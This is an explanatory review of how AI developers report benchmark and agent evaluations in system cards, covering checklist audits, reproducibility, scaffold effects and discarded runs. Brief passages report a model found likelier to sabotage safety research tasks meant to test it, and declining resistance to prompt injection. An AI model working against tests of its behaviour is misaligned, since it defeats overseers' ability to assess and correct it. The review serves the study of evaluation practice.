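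Automated audits can track reporting over time, but a blank field is harder to interpret than a human auditor's zero, because the developer may have omitted the information or the software may have failed to capture it. Reuel and colleagues compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings for rerunning a test, while the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them. Developers do publish some of these settings in system cards, so the zero is probably due partly to how the data was entered into the database. Measuring that effect would require checking the cards themselves.

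### What a high score can hide

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a poor test can still earn full marks. Under the appendix rule, a developer could get full marks for 4.iii by writing: "We did not run the test under other conditions. This is our highest score. We did not check the training data." Readers can at least see from those sentences that the testing was weak. McCaslin and colleagues tried to make the checklist hard to satisfy with empty sentences by replacing vague questions, such as whether a card describes how a test was developed, with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. But a prediction that the model "may improve somewhat with better prompting, with no change to its risk level" would still earn half a point under the criterion on future performance, though it gives readers almost no information.

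An auditor working only from the system card cannot tell whether its statements are true. The card may look complete even if the developer ran a test in six ways and mentions only two. The auditor also may not be able to tell whether a criterion applies when it depends on circumstances. If a card doesn't mention refusals, the model may never have refused, or the developer may have chosen not to report it.

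A percentage also suggests more tolerance for gaps than STREAM allows. STREAM considers a card sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, so a card that scores 90% still fails. It gives half points to recognise incomplete efforts made in good faith.

### Other risks and official guidance

STREAM's first version was still the latest in October 2025. McCaslin and colleagues expected to revise it, and the audit that month called for similar work on other risks and other kinds of test. The original paper covers only benchmarks, apart from an appendix with preliminary advice on uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without help from AI. The appendix has no scoring rules. Auditors examining cyber or agent tests have to adapt the checklist, as in the Heron 2 example, and it will still miss some things. For instance, STREAM covers the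 number of questions and how testers chose a subset, but has no criterion for runs that testers discarded afterwards, a common complication in agent tests.

Government guidance is broader and less exact. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), says that evaluators should at least report a test's purpose, its method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. STREAM addresses conflicts of interest only through the affiliations of the people who designed and graded the test. ISED also explains why uncertainty matters. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better.

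ISED does not attach marks to its recommendations. It supports reporting templates but warns that overly rigid ones could encourage gaming. Precise wording helps two auditors agree on a mark, but it also lets a developer work out the least it can write to earn that mark.

The guidance is thinnest for agents. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI bodies, published best practices for automated tests of language models. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the document is intended for third-party evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. It does not cover tests of agents or safeguards. It notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, but that scaffold design, reliability and test environment setup raise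 further issues, for which it refers readers elsewhere.

One of the documents it recommends is a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and said that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible tests were "only beginning to emerge".

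## What have item-by-item audits found missing?

Four audits from 2025 and 2026 looked for gaps in what developers report, each at a different level of detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* marked three cards against STREAM. *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury's paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examined whether an outsider could verify individual claims. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula compared one Anthropic card with earlier ones and with rivals' cards. *Audit Cards*, by Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), scored 20 reports on what they disclosed about the circumstances of the testing, such as who did it and how much access they had.

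### Three cards against STREAM

The three cards were OpenAI's for o3 (April 2025), Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 (May) and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro (the June version). The auditors graded every chemical and biological benchmark in each card against 23 criteria. For each criterion, they then took the highest grade that any benchmark in any card received, which they call "Best Current Practice". By that measure, developers fully met eight criteria, partly met another eight and did not meet the other seven at all.

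These totals describe a hypothetical card that combines the best reporting of each item from any test. Under STREAM's scoring, it would get eight full marks and eight half marks, or 12 out of 23 points (52%). Real tests met fewer than 16 criteria, even when partly met criteria are counted as met.

| Card | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 | 55% |
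| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | A subset of LAB-Bench (biology research) | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology; weapons of mass destruction proxy | 5 of 19 on each | 26% |

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini come from the best-reported tests in each card, so the other tests in those cards are reported no more fully. The two rows for o3 show how much reporting can vary within one document.

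McCaslin and colleagues wrote some of STREAM's 28 criteria as alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. The auditors apparently reached their overall total of 23 by counting each set of alternatives once. That total can't be the 23 criteria that apply to individual tests, because one of the seven criteria the auditors found unmet applies to the whole card. Some tests have smaller totals in the table because fewer criteria apply to them.

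The auditors single out three of the seven universal gaps: example questions (item 1.iii), full details of elicitation (3.iii) and "falsification" conditions (6.ii), meaning the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. These numbers come from the audit's table of criteria; the audit's text numbers the example questions differently in two places.

No card reported everything that STREAM's minimum requires about elicitation for even one test, though the auditors acknowledge that many developers give some basic information.

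Anthropic's card includes a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, which Anthropic describes as covering "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Without an example question, readers can't tell whether the test requires recall or planning, or whether it calls for broad summaries or exact technical instructions. A high score would be much more worrying in some of these cases than in others. The auditors suggest publishing one question with the pathogen's name removed, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study of biological threats. This would contaminate future training data far less than publishing the full set.

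Both OpenAI and Anthropic had partly addressed falsification. OpenAI set indicative thresholds in advance but kept them largely internal, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark. Neither told readers how it would combine the results. If a model crosses the threshold on three of six tests, the developer can defend either verdict on the model's risk unless it has said beforehand how many crossings matter. The auditors would accept a list of results that would signal a substantially higher risk than expected, rather than a binding formula, and the developer could later revise that list.

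Other gaps would have taken little effort to fill, because one developer had already reported what another left out. All three cards included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test that OpenAI later gave to Astra. Google reported labelled confidence intervals for its result but no human scores (item 5.i-b), while OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores but no labelled intervals.

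Google's card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, showing that it was somewhat better than its predecessors. The auditors added expert scores from published papers. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini, because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, the added scores suggest that Gemini was roughly at expert level, which readers couldn't tell from the card. Google could have shown this by including a few published numbers.

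The auditors caution that three cards from one spring, picked for their detail, may not represent the industry, or even the three companies.

### A tie that depended on the answer format

The virology test also provides the audit's best example of how an evaluation condition can change a conclusion. In the o3 card, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at troubleshooting virology experiments.

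OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one answer from a list. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran o3 and o1 in the format it recommends, where the model must identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The auditors suggest that scores in the easier format may have reached a ceiling, hiding the better model's advantage.

Some arithmetic shows why the harder format might separate the two models. Imagine that every question comes with five statements. A model that picks one at random, when one is correct, is right 20% of the time. If it must instead label each of the five as true or false, random guessing succeeds once in 32 tries, or about 3%. Requiring a perfect set of labels also magnifies small differences in skill. A model that judges each statement correctly 81% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole question right with probability

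0.81^5 ≈ 0.35,

while one that judges each correctly 85% of the time succeeds with probability

0.85^5 ≈ 0.44.

So a four-point gain on single statements would be enough to produce the nine-point gap SecureBio found. This is only an illustration, because real judgements about the same experiment are not independent.

The format is the most obvious difference between the two comparisons, but it may not explain everything. OpenAI used an early variant of the test with a slightly different set of questions, and a different organisation ran the later tests.

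OpenAI disclosed the format in its card, which describes the test as "single select multiple choice", and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the card came out. But the card did not explain how the format affected the result. Under STREAM, a developer that departs from a benchmark's standard method should give this explanation (item 2.ii). OpenAI gave one elsewhere in the same card, where it reported changing ProtocolQA from a multiple-choice test to an open-ended one and said this was to make the test "harder and more realistic".

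The format also affects comparisons with people. Human virologists average 22.1% in the harder format. The 59% that o3 scored in the easier format is 2.7 times that average, whereas its like-for-like score of 44% is about twice the average. The easier format therefore hid o3's progress over o1 and exaggerated its lead over people for anyone who compared its score with the published human average. Naming a condition in a card helps somewhat, but a reader may need to know the benchmark well to understand how that condition affects the results.

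### Whether outsiders can check the claims

Chaudhury applied a harder test than STREAM does, asking whether someone could validate a developer's claim using only what the developer released alongside it. He used a six-field reproducibility rubric to assess 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Only 13 claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol, and lack of access to the evaluation context.

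These problems need different remedies. Suppose the developer of Heron 2, the invented model from the STREAM example, writes that it "strongly resists misuse". Nobody can check that claim because no particular result would contradict it, so the developer would have to write a more precise one. "Heron 2 solves 45% of our intrusion tasks" is precise, but an outsider can't rerun the test without knowing the scaffold and the number of attempts. A longer card could supply those details, but outsiders still couldn't check the claim if the developer kept the 40 tasks private.

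Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and the 21% is a rough figure. He examined fewer than four claims per document on average, so the result depends heavily on which claims he picked. Even if he had picked them at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 33%.

A larger audit found a higher share of supported claims. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on OECD policy. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford. He found 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Of the safety claims, he found 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

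The difference between 21% and 38.1% means little, because a claim can be well supported even if an outsider can't reproduce it, and neither Hugging Face cards nor HELM reports are typical of the system cards that frontier developers write. Mahule's finding that safety claims had weaker support than claims in general is more useful, because safety claims are the ones policymakers most need to check.

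Simula reached a similar conclusion about verifiability after closely reading Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and comparing it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some of these depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks or proprietary methods, and others on very large computing budgets or on settings that customers cannot select. Unlike the other obstacles, the computing budget would remain even if Anthropic described the test perfectly, because most readers couldn't afford to repeat it.

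Simula found the same practices at OpenAI and Google. It credits Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination (test material getting into the training data), but notes that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

Outside testers' experience supports Simula on this point. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, independent evaluators could not test Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly, and those testing Fable 5 had to decide how to score requests that its safeguards refused or passed to another model. The UK's AI Security Institute did test Mythos 5, but the results appeared in Anthropic's own card.

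Outsiders could not use either model for part of that summer. Anthropic published the card on 9 June 2026, suspended access on 12 June to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July, according to a notice in a later Claude model's instructions that Willison (2026) reproduced. Simula's researchers published their analysis during the suspension, when outsiders could no longer check claims that required using the models, although the card had not changed.

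### How developers present declines in safety

Simula's harshest criticism is that Anthropic reported worsening results quietly, under a reassuring headline. The AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. Mythos 5 and its safeguards were also less effective against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the handling of self-harm had got worse. Simula's researchers call the reporting of these declines the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

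The sevenfold figure is not meaningful without the underlying rates. It could describe a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. Either would deserve a prominent place in the card, but they would call for very different responses.

On self-harm, the card only partly supports Simula. In its summary, Anthropic writes that the two models generally "perform similarly to our previous models" on usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Two sentences later, it acknowledges "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The reassuring sentence comes first, but anyone who reads the whole summary will also see the regressions.

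The remedy Anthropic describes is a better reason for concern. Anthropic says it largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt (the standing instructions) for claude.ai, its own chat product. Businesses that build products on the model write their own instructions, so they may not benefit. A reader could easily mistake this reassurance about claude.ai for one about the model.

Simula also criticises a background safeguard that reduced performance on advanced tasks without notifying users. Anthropic seems to have changed course quickly, since it wrote in its 11 June change log that an earlier edition of the card described the "initial version" of such safeguards.

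Simula argues that the pattern is industry-wide and points to comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. OpenAI writes there that the model "performs on par with" GPT-5.4-Thinking on a set of tests for disallowed content, and that regressions in most categories are not statistically significant. "Most" implies that some regressions were significant, and the others may still be real if the tests were too small to detect them. OpenAI did investigate one low score, 0.868 on hateful content, and traced it to translation requests that do not break its rules, which helps readers interpret the score.

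A prompt-injection test in the same card shows how a missing description can make a decline impossible to interpret. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, points out that the score fell from 99.8% for GPT-5.4-Thinking to 96.3% for GPT-5.5, and that OpenAI does not describe exactly what it measured. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, successful attacks rose more than eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. But GPT-5.2-Thinking had scored 97.1%, so the result for GPT-5.4-Thinking may have been the unusual one, and thezvi considers 99.8% too high for a realistic test. A few sentences about the attacks would have helped readers judge whether the decline was serious or the test was too easy.

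In August 2026, Simula's *State of AI in Norway* went further and concluded that nobody should treat system cards as independent safety assurance. It advised organisations with high-risk uses to arrange independent tests in their own setting. However, the independence of outside testing depends on the terms under which it takes place, and reports give very little information about those terms.

### Who ran the tests, and on what terms

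Staufer and colleagues drew on 25 papers about AI evaluation to build a template for what a report should disclose about the circumstances of an evaluation. They applied it to 20 reports on leading models, dated from October 2023 to February 2025. Developers wrote 13 of these, and outside evaluators such as METR and the UK institute wrote seven. They scored each report on nine components, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. As with STREAM, a report could get full marks for disclosing a weakness, for example by disclosing and justifying a lack of review.

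| Component | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested, and why | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Justifications for the method | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity | 0.15 |

"Integrity" covers how the evaluators were chosen, who paid them and whether they had conflicts of interest. Only three of the 20 reports contained anything on this, and each got the minimal score. Those three mostly described contracts with the people who provided human baselines and contained little about the evaluation team.

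All three came from developers. None of the seven reports by outside evaluators got a point for integrity, although readers turn to those reports because they expect independence. Experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed pointed out that developers give outsiders access to their models voluntarily. This makes the omission more serious, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. Readers should at least know what the arrangement was.

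Seven reports gave some information on access and resources, such as whether the evaluators could turn off safeguards, how much computing power they had and how long they worked. Again, none got more than the minimal score. These details are evaluation conditions as much as the scaffold is. Finding nothing alarming in a week with a fully safeguarded model is weaker evidence of safety than finding nothing alarming in two months with an unrestricted version.

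Five of the 20 documents are system cards in the strict sense, and the others include technical papers and evaluators' reports. OpenAI's cards for o1 and o3-mini each got one point for access, while the cards for Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 got none. None of the five got a point for integrity.

Twelve reports mentioned evaluators' expertise, but only three mentioned the evaluators' background. Four disclosed whether they had gone through peer review or another quality check before publication, and five gave the public a way to send corrections. None specified what would make its results out of date, such as substantial further fine-tuning of the model.

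A developer's reporting can vary greatly from one document to the next. Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini 1.5 had the highest average in the sample, at 1.44, but the company's card for Gemma 2, dated the same month, averaged 0.56. Reports from Mistral and DeepSeek scored lowest, at 0.22.

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a three-level scale loses much detail and that 20 reports are not a full survey. The sample also predates STREAM and the final EU Code of Practice, so it cannot show whether either has helped. There was little outside pressure to report such things at the time. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies they reviewed, eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process and only two about access and resources, while the Seoul commitments called for neither.

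### Which gaps recur, and which rest on one audit

The best-established gap is incomplete reporting of how developers ran their tests. The STREAM auditors found that no card covered even the minimum on elicitation, and Chaudhury lists incomplete protocols among the main reasons that claims fail. Staufer and colleagues found detailed information about the scaffold in only some of the reports they examined. Separate teams used different checklists on different sets of documents, so their agreement is unlikely to result from the peculiarities of one checklist.

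Three audits also found that outsiders lack the material they need to check a result. The STREAM auditors looked for at least one example question and found none, Chaudhury reports that access to the evaluation context was missing, and Simula describes results that depend on tools and settings only Anthropic has.

The STREAM auditors found no statement of what evidence would have changed a developer's verdict, and Staufer and colleagues found no statement of when a report's results would expire. These omissions are different but loosely related, since both concern when a reader should stop relying on a conclusion. Each rests on one audit.

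The evidence that evaluators' pay, selection and conflicts of interest are almost never reported also comes from one audit, by Staufer and colleagues, mainly because the other audits hardly looked for this information. Staufer and colleagues simply counted what 20 documents contain, and anyone could repeat the count on newer ones.

Simula's view that Anthropic played down its safety declines is a judgement about emphasis. Careful readers could disagree about it, and no other audit here tested it. The same caution applies to Simula's ranking of Anthropic above OpenAI and Google on contamination, and to Mahule's finding that safety claims have the weakest support. Nobody has yet tested Mahule's finding on a comparable sample of frontier system cards.

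## Do system cards disclose the scaffolds, attempts and excluded tasks behind agent results?

In the documents that outsiders have examined closely, developers usually say how many attempts an agent got and often say which tasks they left out, but they seldom describe the scaffold well enough for anyone else to rebuild it. This omission matters because controlled experiments show that changing the scaffold can move an agent's score by ten points or more.

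### How much the scaffold changes a score

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured how scaffolds affect performance on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace gave five models 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, three times each, under three scaffolds. In ReAct, a standard loop, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The planner-actor-rater scaffold has separate roles for breaking down the task, carrying out the steps and reviewing progress. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

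On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only six points across the three scaffolds, and its best was 82%. So Opus either narrowly beat GPT-5.5 or trailed it by at least 20 points, depending on which scaffold Opus used.

Planner-actor-rater's 28-point lead over ReAct for Opus excludes Claude runs cut off by a fault in Anthropic's API, which mostly affected the two more structured scaffolds. When Starace counts those runs as failures, the lead falls to 14 points. Excluding them is reasonable, since the fault wasn't the model's. But the fault occurred when an attempt to fetch a web page returned an error, and questions that lead to such errors may be harder than average. Starace reports both figures, and the true gap is probably between them.

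ReAct also had slightly different tools (a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor), so comparisons with it mix the effects of the loop and the tools. The other two scaffolds had identical tools. On the harder questions, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75% with planner-actor-rater and 86% with planner-then-executor, although the confidence intervals overlap.

Starace had predicted that the scaffold would matter less for stronger models. That was true of Anthropic's models on the easier questions. With the faulty runs removed, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so a developer can't assume that scaffolds will matter less as its models improve. All five models ran with reasoning switched off, and the effects might be larger or smaller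 with it on.

Starace cites two other studies. Pimpale and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of coding tasks with light elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation, a gap about as large as the one for Opus. Ndzomga tested 33 scaffolds and found that changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the agents' rank order stable. If Ndzomga's result holds widely, a missing scaffold description matters less to readers choosing between models than to those checking whether a score is above a danger threshold. However, the reversal between Opus and GPT-5.5 is a reason to doubt that rankings always stay stable.

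Scaffolds have less effect, on average, on tests that don't require tools. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on four safety benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered both directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin Gringras had set in advance for treating scores as equivalent. A map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question among several workers and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

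The map-reduce scaffold altered the test because it usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question. The workers then answered an open-ended question, and a final step turned their replies into a choice. Gringras found that switching the same items between the two formats moved scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because each format has its own scoring method. Another scaffold, which gave every worker the whole question, made almost no difference. On multiple-choice items, 772 of 1,100 answers passed both with and without it.

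The effects on some models were much larger than the averages. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy test fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. A developer therefore can't assume that a scaffold's average effect applies to its own model. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build much of the test software and asks for replication by a team using a different model, though the overall map-reduce result holds when Opus is left out.

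### One coding benchmark, many set-ups

SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing 500 real software problems, and for a long time developers reported it with almost every release. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a post from May 2026, traces how they ran it. Its author also wrote the OpenAI post explaining why the benchmark no longer gave a useful signal. In the table below, a dash means the May post doesn't cover the item, though the developer may well have reported it.

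| Model | Tasks | Runs averaged | Tools and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | – | Command line, file editor, planning tool |
| Claude 4 | 500 | – | Planning tool removed, reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500, apparently | 5 | Apparently as for Claude 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 25 | Reasoning on |
| Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 | – | 5 | Maximum reasoning effort |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 477 | 4 | – |
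| Gemini 3 (Google) | 500, apparently | 10 | Command line, file operations, submit tool |

In the Opus 4.6 card's table of SWE-bench Verified scores, only those for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are comparable with each other, according to the post. That is a little too strict, because some changes in test conditions affect scores more than others. Averaging 25 runs instead of five only makes the average steadier. The 23 tasks that OpenAI left out can change a score on the full set by at most 4.6 points, which is enough to reorder models with close scores but not to make a weak model look strong. The effect of turning reasoning on or removing a tool has no such limit, and nobody can correct for it without running the test again.

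The post could reconstruct this history only because the developers had published most of it. Anthropic changed its set-up more often than OpenAI did, and readers could learn of the changes from its system cards. A checklist like STREAM would give credit for each of those disclosures, but they would not make the scores comparable. Google gave few details with Gemini 2.5 but has since published a separate methods document with its releases. OpenAI kept the same 477 tasks from o3-mini until it retired the benchmark, but the post notes that OpenAI reports many of its results on other tests without saying how it ran the tests or how many times.

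### Scaffolds

Developers report the scaffold worst of the three conditions. They often publish just a list of tools, such as the three that Google names for Gemini 3. This is useful, but Starace found an 11-point difference for Gemini between two scaffolds with the same tools. Readers also need to know whether the model plans first, whether anything checks its work, what happens when a tool fails and when the run stops.

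Anthropic's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on RE-Bench shows how hard scores can be to interpret when those details are missing. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research tasks made by METR, on which a score of 1 corresponds very roughly to a human expert. On a subset of the tasks, Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for its predecessor, which looks like a small improvement. But METR had already tested the predecessor on the same subset and got 0.51, so the gap between the two testers' scores for that model was ten times the gap Anthropic reported between the two models.

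Anthropic acknowledged that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's, attributed this to differences in internal infrastructure, and said it aimed to reduce those differences. Readers had no way to tell whether this meant a weaker scaffold, fewer attempts or another way of combining scores. If the scaffold was the cause, Anthropic had underestimated both models, and the low scores were little evidence of whether either could do research engineering. If the cause was the scoring, Anthropic's conclusion might have been sound.

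Disclosing a poor scaffold doesn't repair the test. In a set of cybersecurity tests called CyberSecEval 2, Meta let models answer without step-by-step reasoning or tools, got low scores, and inferred that language models were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence in their current state. Outside researchers repeated the tests with both aids, and on one of them the score rose from 5% to 100%. In the next edition Meta listed the missing aids as a limitation but kept the same method. The report became more complete, but the results were no better a guide to how dangerous the models were. (The models in question were not in fact dangerous hackers, but the test couldn't have established that.)

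How a card describes the scaffold also matters for hacking tests, where one missing tool can stop a capable model. Google ran the challenges for Gemini 2.5 Pro without internet access, for security reasons, and reported that the model had passed an early-warning threshold but still struggled with most of the hard challenges. It did not list the other tools in the card. The restriction was sensible, and Google was right to disclose it, but an attacker would have internet access. The result is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, and readers can't estimate how much it understates that ability without knowing the rest of the scaffold.

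### Attempts

Developers report the number of attempts better than they report scaffolds or excluded tasks, at least in recent documents. OpenAI gives both one-attempt and four-attempt scores for GPT-6 Astra on a reverse-engineering test, and Anthropic's standard practice is to average five attempts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* uses one attempt per task unless the document specifies otherwise, with default sampling settings. For smaller benchmarks, Google averages over "multiple trials" but doesn't give the number in its general rule, so readers depend on the notes for each benchmark.

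The number of attempts can matter as much as the scaffold. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, where the model had one attempt at each task. When it later recalculated the same model's score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.

Anthropic used to plan on making ten attempts at each task in tests of this kind and counting the task as passed if one succeeded. It reasoned that a developer could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeds much more often. By mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had both moved to one attempt for AI research tasks. A single attempt costs less, but Anthropic's earlier argument still applies to any test meant to warn of a dangerous ability.

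Reporting on hacking tests has had worse gaps. Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently triggered Google's early-warning alert by solving four of the 12 hardest challenges in a new set, but Google didn't give the number of attempts in the card. Solving four on the first try would suggest that the model can solve such problems fairly reliably, whereas if it had ten tries at each, some of the successes could be luck. Anthropic published no score for Claude Opus 4 on three simulated networks. It wrote only that the model generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had passed two of the three.

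The rule for combining attempts can also change while the benchmark keeps its name. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, OpenAI let o1 answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer. It cut this to eight answers for o3, and by GPT-5 it seems to have dropped this method and given the model tools instead, according to *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*. OpenAI warned readers not to compare results with and without tools. AIME isn't an agent test in its original form, but it comes close to one when the model has tools.

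Scoring rules deserve as much attention as the number of attempts. When Gringras rescored answers with a program that looks for typical refusal phrases, instead of a language model that reads the whole answer, four of five exploratory findings were spurious, reversed or inflated. Readers can't interpret a close result if they know how many attempts were made but not who or what graded them.

### Excluded tasks and discarded runs

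Developers that exclude whole tasks often say so and give a count, as Anthropic did for the 34 tasks it dropped from ProgramBench. Naming the tasks is more useful, because outsiders can then run their own models on the same subset. It also helps to use the same subset consistently. OpenAI's scores on its 477-task version of SWE-bench Verified were hard to compare with Anthropic's, but OpenAI's own models could still be compared with each other.

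Discarded runs are harder to detect. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* describes a hypothetical case in the weeks before a launch. A team plans ten runs, three fail because of infrastructure problems, and the team reports an average of five because everyone else is ready to release the model. The card would accurately describe the score as an average over five runs. That score is fair if the failures had nothing to do with the model's performance, but too high if long or difficult runs were more likely to crash, and readers couldn't tell which from the card.

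Excluding runs can matter in practice, as leaving out the faulty Claude runs in Starace's experiment doubled the measured advantage of one scaffold. Starace also reported the missing runs adequately. He planned 6,255 runs and completed 5,907, explained what had stopped the others, and published the results under three rules for handling the failures. A developer could do the same in two or three sentences by stating how many runs it planned, how many it counted, and how the score changes if every missing run is counted as a failure.

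Reporting on excluded tasks is the hardest to grade. An auditor can usually tell when a card lacks a scaffold description or the number of attempts, but if a card doesn't mention exclusions, the developer may have had none to report.

### What a database of results can show

*Evaluation Cards* finds far larger gaps in reporting than the documents above suggest. In its database of published evaluations, 96.5% of 50,461 results (each one model's score on one benchmark by one metric) lack at least one setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test. This is not the share of results with a missing scaffold, because any one missing setting is enough for a result to be counted. The limit on output length alone is missing from 95.6% of all results, and temperature is missing from 93.9%.

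For agent tests, the required settings also include the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the limits on each run. No agent result in the database includes the plan or the limits. This is probably partly because of how the database collects its records, since some developers publish limits, such as OpenAI's 300-turn limit on GPT-5.6 Sol. The required settings don't include the number of attempts, but the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the database, now asks developers to disclose it, along with the test set and the scaffold's name and version.

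The database is more useful for showing how rarely anyone checks a developer's number. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party has reported a result. Where several organisations have measured the same thing, 94 of 181 groups of results (51.9%) differ by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Some of those disagreements will be chance, since the threshold ignores sampling error, but differences in set-up are an obvious possible cause of the rest. Agent benchmarks, which depend most on the scaffold, have the highest share of results reported only by the developer, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

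### The newest results

Most people see agent scores in a release table before they open the system card, if they open it at all. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, illustrates how much of the card's information such a table keeps. These are five of its agent results, with the conditions printed beside them.

| Test | Claude | OpenAI | Google | Conditions beside the scores |
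|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1% | 42.8% | 41.1% | Claude at "xhigh" effort, Gemini at medium |
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% | None |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% | Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | 89.3% | 79.5% | 81.5% | "Offline set, partial" |
| CyScenarioBench (hacking) | 76.3% | 61% | – | Each lab's scores come from "unique tasks" |

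The OpenAI model is GPT-6 Astra and the Google model is Gemini 4 Carbon, except on CyScenarioBench, where the scores are for Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber. According to notes below the table, unless otherwise marked, scores reflect each model's highest available effort and the Fable scores include safeguards. Anthropic doesn't give scaffolds or numbers of attempts on the page and refers readers to the system card for its methods.

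The note on CyScenarioBench matters because, if each developer's models faced different tasks, a 15-point lead could come from an easier set. The two scores shouldn't share a row without that warning, and Anthropic deserves credit for printing it. The word "partial" is less helpful for OSWorld, because readers can't work out how much the missing tasks might matter without knowing how many there were.

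The highest effort setting does not always give the best score. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 first said that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "max" effort. Two days later, Anthropic corrected the setting to "high". A completeness audit would have given the first version credit, even though the setting it reported was wrong.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, includes a table of results and links to a separate page for the details of the method. STREAM requires information to appear in the card itself, so nothing on the linked page would count. That seems harsh when readers only have to click a link, though a linked page can change or disappear while the card stays the same.

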